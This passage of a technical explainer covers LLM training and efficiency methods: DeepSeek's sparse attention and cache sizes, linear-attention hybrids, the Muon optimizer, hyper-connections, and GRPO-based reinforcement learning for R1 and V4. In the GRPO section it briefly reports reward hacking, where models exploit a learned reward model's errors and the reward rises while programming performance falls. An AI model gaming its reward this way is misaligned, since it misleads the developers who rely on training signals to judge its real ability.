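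Only 4 of the 40 layers work in Full mode, so only these four store entries for the whole text. DeepSeek also reduced the entries to 4-bit numbers. An entry has 512 numbers, which take 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors. The indexer's key takes another 68 bytes, which makes 356. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token:

3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890 bytes per token

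*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. A million-token text takes up less than 1 GB in this cache, but would take up 70 GB in V3's.

The model's first 20 layers also form an encoder and its last 20 a decoder. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes keys and values from the output of the layer below, so every prompt token has to pass through all the layers. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's long-range keys and values come directly from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens can skip the decoder. Those tokens use 8 billion active parameters each, instead of the 16 billion needed for generation. This is useful for agents, programs that read long files and tool outputs but write relatively little. The smaller cache comes from CSA2 and the 4-bit format. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that the split into encoder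 and decoder does not shrink the cache by itself.

Indexing also takes less compute. The decoder's first layer scores the whole text, makes its own selection, and sets aside up to 16,384 promising positions. The four later layers that run an indexer search only these positions. At a million tokens, the indexers score about 2.6 million entries in total, a third as many as V4-Pro's indexers. Attention reads about 25,000 entries. Generating a token takes only a quarter more FLOP when the text is a million tokens long than when it is 4,000.

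DeepSeek returned to NSA's approach with V4.1-Flash, training it with sparse attention from the first step on texts of 64,000 tokens, and reports no instability. Sparse attention therefore reduces compute in pre-training too. With V3's full attention, texts of that length would raise training compute from about 220 billion to 710 billion FLOP per token.

Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scores 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a harder version of LongBench, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the much larger V4-Pro. It roughly equals V4-Pro on several knowledge and programming tests, but DeepSeek had also improved the training data, so these scores are weak evidence about the attention design. Still, the comparison with V4-Flash shows no obvious damage from shrinking the cache to a quarter of its size.

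An October update cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 to 1.3 yuan without changing the architecture, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). The savings came from shorter answers, fewer retries and more frequent reuse of cached text, so the cost of a task depends on much more than attention.

### Linear attention and other routes

Moonshot published a block-wise method, Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), in the same month as NSA. According to Fu and colleagues, MoBA pools the keys in each block into one and selects the blocks whose pooled keys best match the query. Unlike NSA, it has no separate compressed branch. Moonshot did not use MoBA for Kimi K2, which has MLA with full attention.

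Fu and colleagues propose a way to avoid scanning the text at all. A router assigns each token to 8 of 32 heads, and each head stores only its own tokens. A query then reads a sixteenth as many entries as in a model where all 32 heads store every token. They have tested this only on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

Linear attention makes a more radical change by removing the growing cache. Ordinary attention puts each dot product through an exponential function, which forces the layer to compare the query with every key separately. Without the exponential, the order of the calculation can change:

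Σ (q(t) · k(s)) v(s) = [Σ v(s) k(s)ᵀ] q(t), summed over the earlier tokens s

The part in square brackets is a grid of numbers, called the state, that does not depend on the query. The layer keeps one state and updates it after every token. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so total computation grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square.

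The drawback is the state's fixed size. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the state holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. After thousands of tokens, it can only be a summary, and the model may no longer recall an exact name or number. Sparse attention keeps the individual entries and can still look them up.

Most labs that use linear attention therefore combine it with some layers of full attention. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has three linear layers for every full one. Only the full layers have a cache that grows with the length of the text, so the cache is up to 75% smaller than it would be with full attention in every layer. Alibaba used the same ratio in Qwen3-Next, with a related kind of linear layer.

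MiniMax had tried such a hybrid earlier, in MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, which combined full attention with a linear form called Lightning Attention. But it went back to full attention for M2, released in October 2025. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes M2 as using GQA in all 62 layers.

MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains the decision. During the development of Text-01, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests and in small-scale experiments. At a larger scale, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax then developed measures of this weakness, which the standard tests had not revealed, and worked on improving the hybrid.

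For M2, MiniMax also tested hybrids in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. On one task in RULER, a long-text test, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 90.0 with full attention to 72.0, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. The efficient layers also had no ready-made support for prefix caching, which reuses the cache when several requests begin with the same text, and they worked poorly with the modules that M2 uses to draft several tokens at once. In training, memory access limited their speed, so the reduction in arithmetic did not bring an equal reduction in time.

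Many readers took M2 as proof that efficient attention does not work, but the blogger tscholak, whose team builds hybrid models and so has a stake, replied that MiniMax's reasoning strengthens the case for hybrids. MiniMax's findings also apply less to DSA than to the designs it tested, because DSA can still select any token in the text, while a sliding window makes old tokens unreachable in that layer and a linear state blurs them. The finding about evaluation does apply to DSA and V4, because DeepSeek also relied mainly on standard tests to show that they lose little.

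MiniMax changed course again in May 2026, when it previewed MiniMax Sparse Attention, the design for its next model, M3. According to company figures reported in Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the design processes prompts 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast at a million tokens.

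## The Muon optimizer and constrained residual connections

Mixtures of experts, FP8 and sparse attention reduce or speed up the arithmetic in training. Two other methods are meant to help a model learn more from the same amount of arithmetic. Muon changes how training adjusts the parameters, and manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) change how layers pass vectors to one another. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, and DeepSeek used both methods in V4.

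### How Muon differs from AdamW

Backpropagation works out each parameter's gradient, its effect on the prediction error, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. For years the standard one was AdamW. For each parameter w, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square. After each batch it computes

w ← w − η · m / √v − η · λ · w

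The learning rate η sets the step size. Dividing by √v makes parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly so that none grows too large.

AdamW updates each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices. Muon updates a whole matrix at once. The researcher Keller Jordan first developed it in the United States. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the speed record for training a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

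For a matrix W with gradient G, Muon keeps a running total M and orthogonalises it:

M ← μ · M + G
O ← orthogonalise(M)
W ← W − η · O

μ, usually 0.95, sets how quickly old gradients fade. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, or directions, each with a strength called its singular value. If a few directions in M are much stronger than the rest, the model learns mostly along those. Orthogonalising M keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones, which may carry rare facts and patterns. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis in which Muon learns rare items much faster than plain gradient descent, though the analysis does not compare Muon with AdamW.

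Finding the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which brings every strength to 1 or below. It then repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

Each step leaves the directions unchanged and turns each strength x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Suppose a matrix has two directions, with strengths 10 and 1. The division reduces them to 0.995 and 0.0995. Over the five steps, the weaker one becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.10 and 0.71, while the stronger one ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears.

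The strengths in this example keep jumping between about 0.7 and 1.1 because Jordan's coefficients favour speed over accuracy. For V4, DeepSeek takes eight of these steps and then two with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring both strengths to 1.00. The extra accuracy may not matter, since Moonshot found that ten steps orthogonalised better than five but did not produce a better model.

### Moonshot's scaling experiments

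Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, adapted Muon to larger models at Moonshot. Muon's advantage had faded in longer runs because some parameters grew too large for BF16 to represent precisely, so the team added AdamW's weight decay. They also multiplied each update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. This makes Muon's steps about as large as AdamW's, so a lab can keep the learning rate it has already tuned for AdamW.

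They then trained dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using both optimizers, and fitted a curve to each set of results:

AdamW: prediction error = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)
Muon: prediction error = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

C is the training compute. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same error, but AdamW's curve falls slightly faster, so the gap narrows as compute grows. Extending the curves to the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of K2's final run suggests that Muon would need around 70% of AdamW's compute. This estimate is rough because the published exponents are coarsely rounded and the extrapolation covers a more than 8,000-fold increase in compute.

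Liu and colleagues also trained two otherwise identical mixture-of-experts models with 16 billion parameters, one with Muon and one with AdamW, and compared them after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon model scored higher on HumanEval (37.2 against 29.3) and MATH (19.8 against 16.1). The two were almost level on MMLU, and the Muon model was two points behind on BBH.

Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running quantity per parameter instead of two. But it needs the whole gradient matrix in one place, and large runs normally split matrices across chips. Liu and colleagues put the optimizer's share of training time at 1% to 3%. *Gram Newton-Schulz* (2026), a Princeton thesis, considers the slower steps a significant drawback but finds that Muon saves time overall.

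### Exploding attention scores and Kimi K2

Moonshot ran into a new problem when it trained a larger test model, with 53 billion parameters. The attention scores (the scaled dot products of queries and keys) quickly passed 1,000. Scores this large usually cause spikes in the prediction error and sometimes make training diverge. *Kimi K2* reports that this problem occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW.

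The existing remedies were unsuitable. Capping the scores does not stop the underlying dot products from growing. Normalising every query and key requires the full keys, which MLA avoids computing during text generation.

Moonshot's answer, QK-Clip, shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys. After each update, the program checks the highest score S that each head produced in the batch. If S exceeds 100, it computes γ = 100/S and multiplies both of the head's matrices by √γ. For a head with a top score of 400, γ is 0.25, so the program halves both matrices, which brings that score down to 100. The program doesn't change the position key that all MLA heads share, and instead multiplies the matrix for the matching query by the full γ. Only a few heads need clipping. Moonshot calls Muon with this addition MuonClip.

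K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its prediction error. Its highest attention scores were at the cap of 100 early on, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the run.

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, as DeepSeek did V3, but made different choices:

- It kept the multiplications in BF16, because early tests suggested that FP8 could harm quality, and used FP8 only to store some intermediate results.
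- It rejected DualPipe, whose second copy of the parameters would have taken up too much memory in a model with a trillion parameters.
- It gave K2 half as many attention heads as V3. Doubling the heads lowered the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have required 83% more compute per generated token in a text of 128,000 tokens.

The software could also run on any multiple of 32 servers, since Moonshot expected the number of available chips to change.

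Moonshot had a language model rewrite its best training text in different styles so that its models could learn more from it. A model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions scored 28.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the original.

### Independent comparisons

Researchers outside the labs have found much smaller gains from Muon. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared eleven optimizers on dense models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings. They showed that a poor baseline can inflate results, since adjusting the learning rate alone made AdamW about twice as fast in a widely copied setup.

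Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up from Muon and similar optimizers over a well-tuned AdamW fell from 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, the Muon model did no better than the AdamW model on ordinary tests. A curve fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They also found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, when the learning rate falls. Moonshot compared its two 16-billion-parameter models before that point.

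The criticism of poor baselines applies less to Moonshot's scaling experiments, because Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings. The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. *Muon* (2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models with latent attention, found that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP and saved slightly more in bigger models. Moonshot saw the greatest difference between the two optimizers in the routers, which dense models don't have.

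Muon's performance relative to other optimizers also depends on batch size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked Muon below some improved versions of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this result to the benchmark's small batches, which had at most 100,000 tokens in its most thoroughly tuned experiments. Their own experiments used at least 400,000. K2 used batches of 67 million tokens and V4-Pro up to 94 million, so large runs are closer to the conditions that favour Muon.

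*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports a test of training stability rather than speed. In training runs of about 25 billion tokens each, the size of a Portuguese model's gradients varied less than half as much with Muon as without it.

The models in these comparisons were all much smaller than K2, so how much compute Muon saved on K2 is uncertain. If Muon needed 52% of AdamW's compute, as in Moonshot's comparison, AdamW would have needed 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match K2's 3.0 × 10²⁴. If Muon's speed-up was only 1.1 times, AdamW would have needed 3.3 × 10²⁴. Even that smaller speed-up would save V4-Pro almost a third of the compute that V3's pre-training took.

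Labs have adopted Muon despite the doubts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 among the models trained with it, and PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's. V4's attention design lets DeepSeek normalise the queries and cache entries directly, so V4 does not use QK-Clip. Even with Muon, V4's expert layers caused spikes during training.

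### From residual connections to hyper-connections

In a transformer, attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

F is the attention or feed-forward calculation at step l. This residual connection lets the vector pass forward, and the gradients pass back, through dozens of layers without fading or growing out of control.

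Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, proposed a wider version in 2024. With hyper-connections, each token has several parallel vectors, or streams, usually four. If X holds the four streams as rows, the update is

X(l+1) = B · X(l) + C · F(A · X(l))

A combines the streams into the single vector that the layer F processes, and C distributes the result back over the streams. B, a four-by-four matrix, mixes the streams. Since F still processes only one vector, the FLOP count hardly changes.

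*mHC*, a DeepSeek paper by Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), reports that hyper-connections lowered the prediction error by 0.027 in an early test, and that B accounted for 0.022 of this. But B makes deep models unstable. A stream that starts at the first layer passes through every B in turn, so their effects multiply. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test model has 30 layers with two Bs each. If every B amplified the signal by 14%, the total amplification would be 1.14⁶⁰, or about 2,600 times. Xie and colleagues measured peak amplification of around 3,000 times, and the model's prediction error suddenly rose about 12,000 batches into training.

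### Keeping the mixing under control

DeepSeek solves this by making B doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of the streams stays the same. Such a matrix cannot amplify the signal, and the product of any number of them is also doubly stochastic, so stacking more layers cannot amplify it either.

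To obtain this matrix, the program applies an exponential function to the raw entries to make them all positive. It then divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats both steps. A theorem that Richard Sinkhorn published in 1964 guarantees that any matrix of positive numbers can be rescaled into a doubly stochastic one, as *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains. The table shows these steps for a two-by-two matrix.

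| Step | First row | Second row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive matrix | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Divide the columns | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 | 1, 1 |
| Divide the rows | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.90, 1.10 |
| Divide the columns | 0.68, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.65 | 1, 1 |
| Divide the rows | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.99, 1.01 |
| Limit | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |

If two streams hold the values 10 and 4, the original matrix turns them into 44 and 14. The final matrix turns them into 8 and 6, which add up to 14, just as 10 and 4 do.

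DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the columns do not sum to exactly 1. The small errors multiply over the layers, but the largest total gain that Xie and colleagues measured was about 1.6. *TBP-mHC* (2026) proposes a different construction to avoid this approximation.

Xie and colleagues tested mHC on mixture-of-experts models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its improvement over ordinary residual connections shrank only slightly as the models grew. At 27 billion parameters and 262 billion tokens, mHC lowered the final prediction error by 0.021, and the model trained without the sudden rise.

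| Test, 27-billion-parameter models | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement in scores comes from ByteDance's original idea. DeepSeek's constraint adds a little more, but mainly makes the idea safe to use in large models.

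Without optimisation, four streams require reading and writing the equivalent of 34 vectors per token at each step, compared with 3 for an ordinary residual connection. They also quadruple the data that passes between chips holding successive layers. DeepSeek reduced this overhead by merging operations, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and extending DualPipe to run the extra transfers during computation. With these changes, training with four streams took 6.7% longer than with an ordinary residual connection.

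mHC's improvement seems to justify its overhead. According to Moonshot's curve for AdamW, lowering the prediction error by 1% takes about 20% more compute. If the 27-billion-parameter model's error was around 2, mHC lowered it by roughly as much as that extra compute would have. But this result may not carry over to V4-Pro, whose pre-training used about 1,500 times as much compute as this test. V4 also combined mHC with Muon, while Xie and colleagues had tested it with AdamW.

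## GRPO and reinforcement learning without a critic model

Most of the methods so far make a model cheaper to pre-train or run, but R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, owed its abilities to post-training. DeepSeek trained the V3 base model with reinforcement learning, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO doesn't need the second large model that the usual method trains alongside the first.

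### How PPO uses a critic

In reinforcement learning, an answer's score, or reward, determines how training changes the probability of each of its tokens:

parameter change ∝ A · (gradient of log π)

Here π is the probability the model assigned to the token, and the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. The advantage, A, is the reward minus the model's expected reward on that question. The update makes the token more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative.

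Unexpected results change the model most. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gets a question right nine times out of ten, a right answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9. If it gets the question right one time in ten, the advantages are 0.9 and −0.1.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, uses a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected final reward from the question and the answer so far. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained. A critic the size of V3 would have 671 billion parameters, which take up 1.3 TB in BF16, the memory of 17 H800s. Training it also takes several times that much memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, plus the compute to process every answer.

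The critic's task is also hard because the reward arrives only at the end of an answer. A reasoning model may discard its first attempt halfway through, so it is hard to predict from the beginning how an answer will end.

PPO has a second feature that GRPO keeps. Labs generate many answers at once and use them for several updates, but after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Each token contributes

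min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given limits. If ε is 0.2 and a good token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, ρ is 1.5 but counts as 1.2. Raising the probability further brings no benefit, so a single batch cannot push the model too far.

### Comparing answers within a group

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's prediction:

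A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in answer i gets the same advantage. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group about how to answer.

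Training maximises

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t [min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D]

where n_i is the number of tokens in answer i and t runs over those tokens. D penalises drift from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model:

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

D is zero when both models give a token the same probability. If the model in training has doubled that probability, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. PPO normally subtracts its drift penalty from the reward at every token, and these penalties add up over a long answer, which discourages length. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward.

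Shao and colleagues tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained to solve mathematics problems. They used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the training questions did not cover.

These runs still used a learned reward model to score the answers. In a separate comparison of simpler methods, Shao and colleagues found that training on answers from the current model eventually worked much better than training on answers from the starting model. A lab therefore has to keep generating new answers throughout training.

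### R1-Zero and R1

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek dropped the reward model as well, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A program checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran code against tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors, and because retraining them takes more compute.

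DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the V3 base model without first training it on examples of good reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the final accuracy to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked and revised its own work.

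The V3 base model showed signs of these habits before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics problems and found that it wrote remarks such as "wait" and "let's check". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's pre-training text contained a large amount of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The base model could already produce some correct solutions, and reinforcement learning made them more likely.

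R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, applied GRPO, and collected about 600,000 correct answers from the resulting model. It fine-tuned the base model again on these and 200,000 other examples, then ran a second round of GRPO. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero, but it scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, compared with R1-Zero's 24.7.

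The second round did use learned reward models, for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. In one experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost of this training on 512 H800s, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Part | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
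| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out the V3 base model, which cost far more. It also leaves out the work of the people who rewrote and checked examples, and preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. The results of those experiments gave DeepSeek the confidence to train at full size.

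### What dropping the critic saves

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was at its default of 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1.0. A higher λ makes the advantages depend less on the critic's predictions and more on the reward the answer earned, so PPO did better when it relied less on its critic. The comparison supports the view that GRPO needs fewer computing resources and less tuning, but not that it teaches a model much more than PPO does.

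How much cheaper GRPO makes training depends on which steps take the most time, and generating answers seems to take most of it. Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, Epoch AI estimated that the R1-Zero stage cost about $1 million. It took the batch and group sizes from DeepSeek's earlier work and assumed 8,000 steps with 65,536 answers each, or 524 million answers. R1-Zero used 5.3 million, about a hundredth as many, but cost a fifth of the estimate. Each answer therefore took around 20 times as much chip time as Epoch had assumed from the speed of pre-training. Longer answers may explain part of the gap, but slow generation probably explains more.

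DeepSeek's training schedule points the same way. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, which DeepSeek then used for 16 updates. R1-Zero's 198 hours of training covered 650 such rounds, so a round took about 18 minutes. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch assumed, the 16 updates would take

6 × 37 billion × 8,192 × 4,000 / (512 × 3.43 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 41 seconds

at V3's pre-training speed. Even with answers of 10,000 tokens, they would take less than two minutes. Generation is slower because the model has to write each answer one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which Epoch says DeepSeek served R1 to users, an answer at the original limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. DeepSeek had the model draft several tokens at once to shorten the wait for the longest answers.

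A critic would have had to process the same tokens as the updates, so it might have added a minute or two to each round. By this rough estimate, GRPO saved perhaps a tenth of the chip time. The memory saving was larger, though DeepSeek's software also moves models off the chips when a training stage does not need them.

To work without a critic, GRPO needs many answers to each question. With 512 answers per batch, PPO could cover 512 different questions, while R1-Zero used 16 answers per question and covered only 32. Many groups may also be useless because every answer in them is wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of cases (0.95¹⁶). If it solves the problem 1% of the time, they all fail in 85%. Larger groups are less likely to fail completely, but each takes more compute to generate.

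### Biases and repairs

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that two divisions in GRPO's formula distort training. One divides by the length of the answer. Suppose two wrong answers have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the long answer then receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does, so the model can learn to write longer wrong answers. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

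This bias could explain part of why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. But both length and accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, so the model also seems to have benefited from the higher limit. Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular PPO programs, so the length bias is not unique to GRPO.

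The other distortion comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 when 8 of 16 answers are right and 0.24 when only one is. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of the harder question relative to the other. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes both divisions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it kept accuracy the same and stopped wrong answers from growing longer. They also left out the drift penalty, which saved the memory and compute needed to run the reference model. In 27 hours on eight A100s, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score 43.3% on AIME 2024. Part of that score may come from the base model's earlier training, which they suspect included questions that Alibaba had joined to their answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting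 longer without getting more accurate.

DAPO, another variant from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally regardless of the length of its answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several averaging methods on a small Qwen model. With GRPO's method, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones.

DeepSeek has adopted one of Dr. GRPO's two changes to GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, but still divides each answer's loss by its length.

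V3.2's other changes reduce training instability, much of which comes from using different software to generate answers and to train on them. Small numerical differences between the two can send a token to one set of experts during generation and another during training, so the update changes parameters that did not produce the answer. DeepSeek now records which experts each token used during generation and uses the same ones in training, which it considers crucial for stability.

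It also ignores wrong answers that the current model has become very unlikely to write. A model benefits most from its own mistakes, and penalising answers it would no longer give can mislead it. DeepSeek also corrected the drift penalty, because the original estimate could produce extremely large updates for tokens that were much less likely under the current model than under the reference model. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none sometimes worked better.

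In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which computes one ratio ρ for each answer, adjusted for length, and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. This makes training less sensitive to sudden changes in a few tokens' probabilities, which are common in mixture-of-experts models.

### A growing share of the compute

R1 was cheap to train partly because reinforcement learning was still a small addition to pre-training, though that changed within a year. The table compares each model's post-training compute with the 2.664 million chip-hours used to pre-train V3.

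| Model | Post-training (H800 hours) | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | more than 266,000 | more than 10% |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the figure for V3, which probably excludes the training of the early R1-type models from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. For V3.2, DeepSeek gives only the share, so the figure in hours is correct only if that share refers to V3's original pre-training. DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as it used more compute for reinforcement learning, and expects additional compute to help further.

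DeepSeek spent part of the extra compute on training specialists, separate copies of the V3.2 base model that each underwent large-scale reinforcement learning in one of six fields: mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. DeepSeek then used these specialists to generate training data for the final model. A model trained on this data did only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field, and a final round of GRPO across all fields closed the gap.

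Agent tasks also take more work to prepare and score than mathematics problems. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because testing each answer took too long. For V3.2, it used about 24,700 coding tasks and 50,300 search tasks. A program built from V3.2 set up the code repositories and checked that the tests worked. DeepSeek also generated 1,827 artificial environments, such as a travel database for planning a trip under a budget. It kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, since a task on which every attempt fails provides no training signal for GRPO.

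Longer answers make a model more expensive to train and use. DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with a weaker penalty on length. The variant's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 2,701, compared with 2,386 for the main model, but it used 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with 42,000. DeepSeek kept the stricter penalty for the main model to limit cost.

### V4's specialists and on-policy distillation

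DeepSeek again used GRPO to train V4's specialists, including separate ones for different amounts of reasoning. But *DeepSeek-V4* describes a new way of combining them, on-policy distillation, which replaces the final round of GRPO. The final model, or student, writes its own answers. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards those of the relevant specialist, its teacher. The loss is

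Σ w_i · KL(student ‖ teacher i), summed over the teachers

where w_i is a teacher's weight, and KL is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. The student gives a token probability p and the teacher gives it q. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gives them 0.5 and 0.5 and the teacher 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. When the student reaches 0.8 and 0.2, it is only 0.04.

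GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, while a teacher model gives separate feedback on each token. But the teacher must already be able to solve the problem, so DeepSeek still needs GRPO to train the specialist models that serve as teachers. It used more than ten teachers for V4, and says the method avoids the loss of performance that often comes from training on all fields at once or averaging the specialists' parameters.

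One version of on-policy distillation needs fewer computing resources because it compares probabilities only for the token that the student chose. DeepSeek found this version's estimates too noisy and often unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Storing these for all the teachers would take too much space. The software instead stores each teacher's final vectors and recomputes the probabilities when needed. It sorts the training examples by teacher so that a chip holds only one teacher's output matrix at a time.

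V4 also uses no separate reward model for tasks that a simple program can't check, such as writing. The model being trained grades its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. Training therefore needs one fewer large model and fewer human ratings, but the model may overlook the same problems when grading that it overlooked when answering.

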